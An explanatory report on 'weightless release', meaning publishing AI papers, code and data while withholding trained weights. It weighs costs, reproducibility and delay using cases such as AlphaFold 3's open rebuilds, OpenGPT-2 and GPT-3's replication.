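# Releasing AI research without the trained weights: a middle path in the open-source debate

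## What a model release contains and why the weights are singled out

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. The weights store whatever a language model has learned about grammar or chemistry, so anyone who copies them has more or less copied the model. After training, the developer has to decide how much to share. People usually describe the choice as open or closed, meaning either anyone can download the model or it stays on the company's servers.

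A developer can also take a middle option and publish the research paper, the code, the training data, or all of these, while keeping the weights back. The field has no settled name for this, so this report uses "weightless release". Outsiders learn how the developer built the model and may get the tools to build another, but they don't get the model itself. Whether this is a compromise or only a delay depends on what each piece lets people do.

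### The parts of a release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), give an inventory of the pieces in an appendix. It leans on two terms. Compute is the processing work that training or running a model takes, counted in arithmetic operations or in money. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The main entries, slightly condensed, are these:

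| Part | What it is | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The developer's account of methods and results | Learn, at a high level, which techniques made training work |
| Architecture | The design of the network: its layers, their sizes and how they connect | Alone, understand how to train similar models; with the weights, run or fine-tune the model |
| Hyperparameters | Settings chosen before training, such as model size and learning rate | Skip an expensive search for good settings and get a better model from the same compute |
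| Data-processing code | Programs that collect, clean and load the training data | Rebuild the pipeline that feeds the model |
| Training code | Programs that build the model and adjust its weights on the data | Train a model from scratch, given data and compute |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Study what went in; with architecture and training code, train a model |
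| Trained weights | The final numbers | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model at very low cost |
| Inference code | Programs that run a trained model to produce outputs | Run the model, given its weights, and see how to do so efficiently |
| Tacit knowledge | What the engineers know and have not written down | Train advanced models more efficiently |

Most of the entries in the right-hand column depend on having other components too. Training code can't train a model without data, and weights are meaningless numbers without the architecture. But someone who has both the weights and the architecture needs little else to run the model. They still need inference code, but Seger and colleagues point out that a programmer can easily write it, or have ChatGPT write it, and that it need not match the original. Withholding only the inference code would therefore do little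 to stop others from running the model.

The code alone doesn't determine how a model will behave. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), compares the architecture to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the building. If anything, the analogy understates the importance of the weights, because furniture costs less than a building, whereas training the weights takes nearly all the money spent on a model. A reader with the complete source code can assess what the system could in theory do, and with data and compute could try to replicate the results, but can't tell how the finished model will answer a question.

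Data can also be more or less open. Nobel and colleagues note that developers often filter and rank their training data with smaller models that they do not publish, so even a public dataset can carry selection biases that outsiders cannot trace. Developers cannot simply upload tacit knowledge, the last row of the table. Seger and colleagues consider it often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced systems. This supports the view that withholding the weights creates a barrier, because a group with all the code and data may still lack what the original team knew.

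### Why developers treat the weights differently

Cost is a large part of why the weights are singled out. Seger and colleagues estimated the costs for Llama 2 70B, the largest of the Llama 2 language models that Meta released in 2023. Meta reported about 1.72 million hours of training time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. At $1 to $2 an hour, that comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training and pays only to run the model, which takes two such chips at a combined rent of about $4 an hour. A 750-word prompt costs between 0.2 and 6 cents. Even at 6 cents, $1.7 million would buy about 28 million prompts.

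The gap has probably widened for leading models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a large model can still be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a component and making it usable, and prices the hardware for two large open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download). Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needs about $256,000 worth. Neither figure includes servers. Few hobbyists will spend that much, although renting is cheaper for short jobs, and some smaller models derived from the large ones run on a personal computer. These sums are still tiny compared with the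 cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when someone runs a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues also report that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove. This freedom from the company's control is also why many people want the weights. Researchers can adapt a model to a minority language, for instance, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to a third party. Withholding the weights prevents these uses as well as the misuse of downloaded copies.

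Finally, publication is permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have stored or reposted. A company can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, but nobody can make people who downloaded a copy install an update, and Seger and colleagues observe that someone exploiting a flaw has good reason not to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the safety of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall a released model.

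Nobody can recall a paper, a code repository or a set of weights once it has been released. The weights are singled out because anyone with a copy has a working model the same day, without having to find the data, chips and people needed to train one from the code.

The weights may deserve less attention than they get, for two reasons. First, keeping a set of weights private achieves less when comparable weights are already public, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Bengio and colleagues discuss this in terms of "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and technologies already pose. They caution that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can add up to a large increase. Second, Nobel and colleagues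 criticize policymakers for focusing on the weights and neglecting the other components. They cite a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that dealt almost entirely with the risks of open weights. They argue that each component has its own benefits and drawbacks when public, and that open weights are necessary but not sufficient for a truly open model.

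### Solaiman's gradient

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the open-or-closed choice with six levels of access. The examples reflect how developers first released each system:

1. **Fully closed.** Outsiders have access to no part of the system. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher are the examples.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and studies its effects in between, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019.
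3. **Hosted.** People use the model through an interface that the developer runs, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. **Cloud-based or API.** Other people's programs send requests to the model on the developer's servers, as with GPT-3.
5. **Downloadable.** People can download the model but not every other component; the training data, for example, may be missing. Meta's OPT-175B is one.
6. **Fully open.** Everything is available, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community.

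Solaiman's scale has no separate level for a release without weights. Its levels mostly track access to the model, so such a release sits at the closed end, next to Imagen and Gopher. That is fair if the developer publishes only a paper, since Imagen and Gopher were also described in papers. It fits badly if the developer also publishes training code and data, because Solaiman defines a fully closed system as one whose components are all inaccessible. Seger and colleagues define the downloadable level, level five, loosely as some combination of training code, weights and data, so a release of code and data without weights would qualify. They add that releases at this level usually include the weights.

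Another part of Solaiman's paper fits this case better. It sorts what a developer can release into access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (such as documentation, evaluation results and information about the data), and components that help them replicate it (such as the technical paper, training code and configuration settings). A release without weights withholds the model but includes some or all of the rest. How closed it is therefore depends on whether the concern is using the model or learning how to make one. Solaiman classes the replication components as high-risk for misuse because people can repurpose them. However, replicating exactly the same model would also require all of its original training data.

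Later schemes have the same gap. Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a seven-level ladder in which every level with public code or data also has public weights. The top tier of the G7 typology of AI openness requires weights, deployment code, training code and the full training data. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open language models, defines open source in his lecture *Open Language Models* as the weights plus the data and code. In current usage, then, a developer who publishes everything except the weights has not released an open model of any kind.

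### What Seger and colleagues argue

The GovAI report uses "open-source" more loosely than Lambert does. Seger and colleagues call a model open-source if at least its architecture and trained weights are public, whatever the licence permits. Most people would now call such a model "open-weight". The report sets licences aside because breaches are hard to trace once anyone can download a model, and because licence terms will not deter a person planning serious harm.

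The paper argues that the dangers of open-sourcing some future highly capable foundation models can be expected to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should hold off in those cases, "at least initially". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, and a "highly capable" one performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. The risks in question are extreme, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. The paper does not claim that the models of 2023 were already that dangerous, and it holds that open-sourcing had done substantial net good up to then. Release could come later, since a model might become safe to release once defences improve. The paper has more than twenty authors, and a note on its first page states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

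The authors discuss releasing a model without its weights in section 2.2, where they define "open-source". They write that developers sometimes publish the training and inference code but not the weights. Anyone with enough compute and data could then retrain the model, though they thought only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could do this for frontier models. They therefore conclude that their definition should require public weights. The discussion is only a few sentences long, and it lets them mostly leave this case out of the rest of their argument. The risks chapter opens with a brief reminder that methods exist for replicating a model from partial releases.

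Their one example, Meta's LLaMA before its weights leaked, also fits poorly. By the report's own account, Meta was already giving those weights to selected researchers, and Bengio and colleagues describe the Llama models as coming with inference code but no training code.

Seger and colleagues recommend several alternatives to open-sourcing a dangerous model: staged release, gated download (giving the weights only to approved recipients), research APIs that give trusted outsiders deeper access without a copy of the model, and wider public participation in decisions about AI, for example through citizens' assemblies. They come closest to recommending release without the weights when they call for developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when each component should be public. That would require knowing what people can do with each combination of components, and they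 describe their appendix as only a start on that question.

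## What papers, code and data offer without the weights

Supporters of open-source AI usually argue that it lets outsiders check the models, lets more people improve them, and prevents a few companies from keeping control of the technology. Seger and colleagues ask how well each argument holds up for highly capable models, but they consider releases that include the weights. Releasing research without the weights reduces all three benefits, though by different amounts, because some of the work behind each benefit requires running the model and some requires only reading the released material.

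### Checking a model from outside

Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs from complex safety problems. A discrete bug is a self-contained fault, such as a data leak or a broken login check, that a programmer can often find by reading the code. With published code and data, reviewers can check whether the training program matches the paper's description, search the data for private or biased material, and see whether the developer's test questions ended up in the training set.

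Complex safety problems mostly don't show up in code. Large models develop abilities that nobody programmed into them, and users sometimes discover new ones months after release by writing a clever prompt or connecting the model to other software. Some behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. An evaluator needs to run the model to find any of this. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need nearly full access to the weights.

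Access to a running model doesn't always tell researchers what they need to know, though. Seger and colleagues quote a research team that wanted to measure the effect of instruction tuning, which is training a model to follow requests. The team could query two OpenAI model families, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but left out a comparison of them because it couldn't tell whether both started from the same base model. A published paper could have supplied that information in a sentence or two.

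### Who gets to build on the work

Seger and colleagues also divide progress into types. Integration progress means fitting a model to new uses, as the language-learning company Duolingo did with ChatGPT. They think open-sourcing helps this type most because it lets so many people tinker. Capability progress, which means work on more powerful models, benefits less because the compute, data and skilled people are concentrated in a few large laboratories.

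Releasing research without the weights helps rich laboratories more than small users, the reverse of a release that includes them. A teacher or a small firm hoping to adapt a model gets very little, because they can't fine-tune it without the weights. A rich laboratory gets training methods, tested hyperparameters and perhaps a dataset, all of which it can use directly in its next model. Seger and colleagues note that people hotly dispute whether faster capability progress is desirable at all. That dispute poses a problem for anyone who favours withholding the weights on safety grounds, since the published parts are most useful to the people racing to build stronger systems.

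Smaller groups still benefit, because programs for cleaning data or scoring answers also work with other models, and a university team can try a published method on a small scale.

Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, who said Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion because he did not want "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". A developer that publishes everything except the weights keeps most of that control. It still decides who may use the model, at what price and for how long, and only those who can afford to train a rival can escape its terms. Withholding the weights does less to reduce public control over AI policy, since even full open-sourcing, in Seger and colleagues' view, contributes little to it compared with regulation or citizens' deliberation.

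They also point out that people can benefit from a model without running it. Their example is a drug-discovery system that could equally design poisons. A designated user could run it under supervision, and everyone would still get the medicines.

### The case against withholding the weights

So the losses fall mainly on people without much money. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues make this complaint about AlphaFold3 in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a May 2024 letter to the journal Nature. They write that universities can no longer afford to train many models, which leaves much of the research, and its potential breakthroughs, with for-profit companies. They accept that a company may profit from its inventions, but they object to it taking the prestige of a scientific publication while other scientists can neither reproduce the result nor build on it. Their letter concerned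 a release that lacked code as well as weights, but the argument also applies when only the weights are withheld. A university that receives the code but can't pay for the training run still has no model, while a competing company may soon have one.

Seger and colleagues cite Widder and co-authors, who observe that even the most open release doesn't provide the resources needed to build AI from scratch. This limits what openness can do about corporate power, and it is also why people without those resources want the weights.

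A better reply is that the developer can supply much of what is missing in other ways. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour by sending it queries, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API. Plugins let outside programmers connect a model to their own services. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in API credit as prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions but said it learned little from them that its testers hadn't already noticed. Research APIs could give researchers deeper access. All of these depend on the developer's permission, so they answer the complaint about usefulness better than the complaint about control.

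### Shevlane's "no sweet spot"

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, doubts that a developer can steer how people use a model by choosing which pieces to publish. Selective disclosure works well for facts, such as when a patient reveals one test result and keeps the rest private. Code and weights are closer to know-how, and the same know-how serves good and bad ends. Shevlane concludes that "there exists no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do only good, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for almost anything.

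Microsoft researchers built a chatbot called DialoGPT in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the trained model but withheld the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users couldn't generate replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot and get the same offensive replies. Shevlane accepts that people willing to take the trouble may be more responsible on average, but calls this approach a "very imprecise and insecure" way to control use.

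With DialoGPT, Microsoft's researchers did nearly the reverse of a weightless release. They published the trained weights and withheld a piece of code that people could replace with a web search. A withheld part protects only as far as it is hard to replace. Withholding weights can still offer some protection, because replacing them takes a training run.

Shevlane's main point still holds despite this difference. A high cost screens people by budget, which is a poor guide to their intentions. Withholding the weights will stop a lone scammer, but it will also stop a university group that wants to study the model for bias, and it may not stop a hostile government. Shevlane would rather let people use the model as a tool without giving them the information needed to copy it, so that the developer can set rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane also suggests that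 governments could regulate the company's decisions about access, or that other bodies could take them over.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, the model that prompted the letter to Nature, is also a good test of how long withheld parts stay hard to replace. It predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, drug molecules and other partners. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses it to develop drugs.

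Nature published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on 8 May 2024. Its supplement gives training hyperparameters and pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step but can't be run. The underlying scientific data were already public and came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures. DeepMind withheld the weights and all the working code, and instead offered a free web server for non-commercial use.

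Wankowicz and colleagues found the server a poor substitute. It allowed ten predictions a day, and users couldn't submit the kind of new molecules that chemists design as drugs, so outsiders couldn't test one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. A later review, *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design*, raises the further complaint that a private company had trained a closed model on the Protein Data Bank, which was built mostly with public money and would cost an estimated $20 billion to replace.

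Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts that authors sometimes can't share code openly, for reasons that may include biosecurity, and that it then works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode. According to the letter, written before Skipper's comments, turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort", and outsiders might still be unable to confirm that the copy matched the original.

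#### The rebuilds

The estimate of months was about right. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model first posted in November 2024, half a year after the Nature paper. The team started by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, then changed parts of the design. They trained on Protein Data Bank structures up to September 2021, the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3, and added about 270,000 structures from a dataset that the OpenFold project had already assembled. They estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed about four times as much computing time.

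They then compared the models on 541 recent structures and on 66 from CASP15, a round of the field's prediction competition. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, which they attributed to extra training data for RNA and DNA. On how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules, the differences fell within the margin of error. An improved version, Boltz-1x, passed a set of physical plausibility checks, for things like overlapping atoms, on 97% of its predictions, against about 58% for AlphaFold 3. Unlike DeepMind, Wohlwend and colleagues published the weights, the data and the training code under a licence that permits commercial use.

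The rebuild also served as a review of the method. Wohlwend and colleagues noticed that one layer in the published design lacked residual connections, the shortcuts that make deep networks easier to train, and added them. They also argued that one step of the procedure was unsound in theory, because a model could score almost perfectly in training and then fail in use, though their fix mattered little in the final model. A careful reader can do this sort of checking without the weights, but pseudocode alone doesn't show whether an oddity was in DeepMind's actual program or only in the write-up.

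Other teams took the same approach. *Protenix*, a reproduction from the Chinese company ByteDance, dates from January 2025, and OpenFold3 came out in late October 2025. Drug companies were interested in OpenFold3 before its official release, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes five of them joining forces to train it on their private data. This partly supports the complaint that well-funded organisations gain most, although here they gained from a public reproduction that universities could also use.

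How well the rebuilds perform depends on the test. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and another rebuild, Chai-1, at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors, two kinds of immune protein, recognise their targets. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts the newer Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3, but a 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, puts Boltz-2 ahead, particularly for antibodies. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three more recent models, including a second version of Protenix, beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind is a vendor, but its result is a little easier to believe because it also says that many earlier claims of this kind failed under independent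 testing. Most likely the rebuilds came close within a year, lagged on some of the hardest cases, and have since caught up.

The web server also couldn't offer enough predictions for independent comparisons like these. The antibody study ran each model 20 times per complex, which would take two days for a single complex at the server's limit of ten predictions a day.

#### What DeepMind released later

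After the protests, DeepMind gave way fairly quickly on part of this and promised an open version within half a year, according to a Nature news story reposted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of code and weights for academic use to 11 November 2024. Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), published in Nature on 27 November, recorded the release of the inference code. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* adds that the terms barred commercial organisations from using even the model's predictions.

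In August 2025, Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* still listed a non-commercial licence for the code. By June 2026, the project's public page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, listed the code under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. To download the weights, people must still apply through a form. Google DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion", and nobody may use a copy obtained from anyone else. The page offers code for inference only, so outsiders who want to train such a model still turn to the rebuilds.

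DeepMind has released AlphaFold 3's code, which others had already rewritten, but it still controls the weights, which cost the most to make. That control now achieves less, since a drug company that can't get AlphaFold 3 can download Boltz-2. But AlphaFold 3 was fairly easy to rebuild because the data were public, the supplement was long, and a university team with some help from industry could afford the training.

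### Who still publishes methods

The makers of leading language models usually publish much less than that supplement contained. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, the training method and the make-up of the data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in Nature how it trained its reasoning model R1, but it had already published the weights. Large language models with detailed published methods usually seem to have public weights too, so fuller releases without the weights are fairly rare.

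Developers who withhold the weights also don't get the legal benefits of open source. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties only if the weights are public. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the weights as well.

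## Training the withheld model again

People with enough compute and data can train a withheld model again, a weakness that Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 and that Boltz-1 and the other rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 illustrate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that people who have a model's weights but lack its training code and data can't reproduce it from scratch. A release without weights can therefore publish exactly the parts people need to reproduce the model.

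Training a withheld model again normally produces different weights, because training starts from random numbers. Seger and colleagues point out that the new weights may work as well as the originals, or even better. That is good enough for anyone who just wants to use such a model, but it is less help to a researcher who wants to know whether the original has a particular bias, because every trained model has its own quirks.

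### OpenGPT-2, step by step

In 2019 OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages and was still withholding the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models trained their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they did it.

The students began by rebuilding the training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but had not published the collection. The students gathered Reddit links with more than three upvotes, fetched the pages, and removed near-duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it. OpenAI's paper gave few details about how its team had cleaned the text, and the students tried to ask OpenAI without success, so they had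 to guess at much of this. A sample that OpenAI later made public showed that it had kept shorter documents than the students had.

They adapted the code for Grover, another team's model for writing and detecting fake news, and reused its hyperparameters almost unchanged, so they didn't have to search for good settings. The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing time.

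Finally, the students compared OpenGPT-2 with the original on perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Despite the differences in data, OpenGPT-2 scored close to the original on most of the test sets. The students then published their weights, arguing that plenty of other people could replicate the model and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

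Retraining the withheld model did not require OpenAI's training code. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a high school student could do it with Nvidia's Megatron code and enough money. Nvidia published the code for Megatron, a large language model, in 2019 but kept the trained model. This made commercial sense for a chip company, because the code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, while a finished model would let some of them skip the training.

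### What a larger model takes

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work again to calculate how to adjust the parameters. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

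operations ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a late-2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces how other groups caught up with GPT-3. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the model and sold access through an API, but it didn't release the weights. Meta was the first to succeed in a deliberate attempt to reproduce GPT-3, publishing OPT-175B about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried, but only reached 20 billion parameters with GPT-NeoX-20B.

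Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with 90% confidence that the true cost is between $5 million and $33 million. The estimate for OPT-175B is $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Experiments and failed attempts bring the totals to about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for much of the drop in cost.

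Running a large language model costs far less than training one. Cottier estimates that someone with the weights of BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240.

Cottier also estimated how much each published part saves, again with 90% ranges:

| Published part | Who benefits | Estimated saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Anyone reproducing a GPT-3-like model | 8% of the total compute cost | 1% to 20% |
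| Hyperparameters | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | Meta, for OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and data-processing code | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The hyperparameter rows show what GPT-3's paper saved. The other rows show what publishing the code and data would have saved, since OpenAI released neither. All are one researcher's best guesses, with wide ranges. But even the highest estimate for hyperparameters leaves 80% of the compute cost, and published code would have saved Meta about two weeks out of 23 months. This evidence suggests that a developer who publishes everything except the weights saves others some time and a modest amount of money, but withholds the part that costs the most to reproduce.

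### How fast the price falls

The cost of training a model falls every year, though. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who maintains an open training program called nanochat, reported that he could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, after about three hours of training on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 each year.

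The cost of training GPT-3 fell at a similar rate. Cottier's two estimates for the final training run differ by a factor of seven over two years, or about 2.7 per year. Seger and colleagues cite a cost of at least $4.6 million in June 2020 and a theoretical $450,000 in September 2022, which implies a factor of about 2.8 per year.

Suppose the same trend applied to a current model. A run that costs C today would cost C / 2.5^t after t years. It comes within a budget B when

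t = ln(C/B) / ln(2.5)

If the original run cost $100 million, a group with a $1 million budget would wait t = 4.61 / 0.916, or about five years. A group with $10 million would wait about two and a half years.

These numbers are a poor basis for planning because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements in training depend on scale. In an example with invented numbers, a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient makes a very large one four times as efficient. The GPT-2 trend would miss most of that gain, so the price of training a frontier model could fall by more than a factor of 2.5 a year. It could also fall more slowly if techniques tuned on a tiny model don't work on a large one.

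The formula also covers only the final run, and GPT-3's total compute cost was about four times that run's. Current models need a further stage that GPT-2 did not have. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how a model that has learned to predict text then learns to write code and solve science problems through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Finally, outsiders get the full benefit of better methods only if somebody publishes them.

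### Who can pay, and who knows how

The usual reply to the retraining objection is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain the model. Seger and colleagues put the cost of compute for a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion within some years. Bengio and colleagues give a figure between those ranges for 2026, hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a leading model.

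After GPT-3, cost kept most people from training a similar model. Rethink Priorities reports, with 85% confidence, that for two years every publicly known model of that class came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one, and that no university or small independent group trained one alone.

They sometimes had outside help, though. Google paid for OpenGPT-2's training. CoreWeave, then a new cloud company, gave EleutherAI free computing time because it wanted someone to test its hardware. French research agencies gave BLOOM €3 million worth of compute. The reply also never applied to large companies or states, which can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

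Skill is also scarce, and Cottier ranks it as the second-biggest obstacle after compute. Cottier's cost model shows how the two trade off. At 2022 rental prices, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations would have cost about $820,000 if the chips had run constantly at full speed, which never happens in practice. A top laboratory would pay about $1 million if it got half of full speed, used as much compute for experiments as for the final run, and owned its chips, which Cottier assumes saves 70% of the rental price. A less experienced team would pay about $8.6 million if it got 30% of full speed, used five times the final run's compute in total, and rented at a 37% discount.

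Cottier thought four people with a combined two years of relevant experience could manage on the larger budget. So lack of expertise raises the cost several times, but a rich newcomer can afford it. Public tools narrow the gap further. For example, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Nvidia's Megatron code.

### How long the delay lasts

Even if others will eventually reproduce a model, withholding its weights can be worthwhile if it gives people enough time to prepare defences. Others reproduced GPT-2 in less than a year, AlphaFold 3 in about six months and GPT-3 in nearly two years.

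For current language models, the nearest evidence is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

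Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* gives the highest estimate, using 17 benchmarks: four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

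The choice of test matters for older models too. By Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses different benchmarks and finds that open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 came out that December.

Rivals mostly catch up through their own research, or by other routes such as training on a closed model's outputs, because the leading closed models don't come with a recipe. Moonshot, for example, had no published account of how to train Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model whose score Kimi matched. The lag is therefore roughly the longest that withholding the weights can keep a level of ability out of public hands. If somebody without the recipe releases an equally good model after about four months, the delay is about four months,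 and publishing the recipe could only shorten it.

Publishing the training recipe might not greatly shorten the time others need to reproduce a model. GPT-3 came with a detailed paper and took 23 months to reproduce, while today's leading developers publish far less and their rivals need only three to ten months. The most likely explanation is that many more companies now have the money, chips and staff to train large models, and that this matters more than whether a recipe is public. If so, publishing research without the weights does little extra harm, but withholding the weights doesn't delay rivals for long.

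### Whether the paper gives away too much

Some critics object to publishing the research even when the weights are withheld. They think the ideas behind a model matter more than its weights, because the ideas help with every later model.

The history of GPT-3 gives them some support. Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of later models, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but Cottier argues that they had lacked a clear view of how useful such a model would be and how predictably a bigger one would improve. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months (90% range: one to 18) for anyone else to discover what they contained.

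DeepMind kept the weights of its 2022 model Chinchilla private but published the finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By the paper's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens should match OpenAI's GPT-3. The rule of thumb puts that training at 6 × (1.5 × 10^10) × (1.17 × 10^12), or about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, so the paper alone cut the computation needed to reproduce GPT-3's performance by about two-thirds.

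Cottier concludes that developers should talk privately about the risks of disclosing key insights and stop open-sourcing large new datasets. That advice would rule out much of what makes a release without weights useful.

It is hard to blame papers for the publicity, however. By Cottier's own account, the big surge of interest in GPT-3 came after people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. A company that publishes no research but sells a striking product gives its rivals much the same signal. Delaying publication seems to work better than staying silent about a product already on sale. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly.

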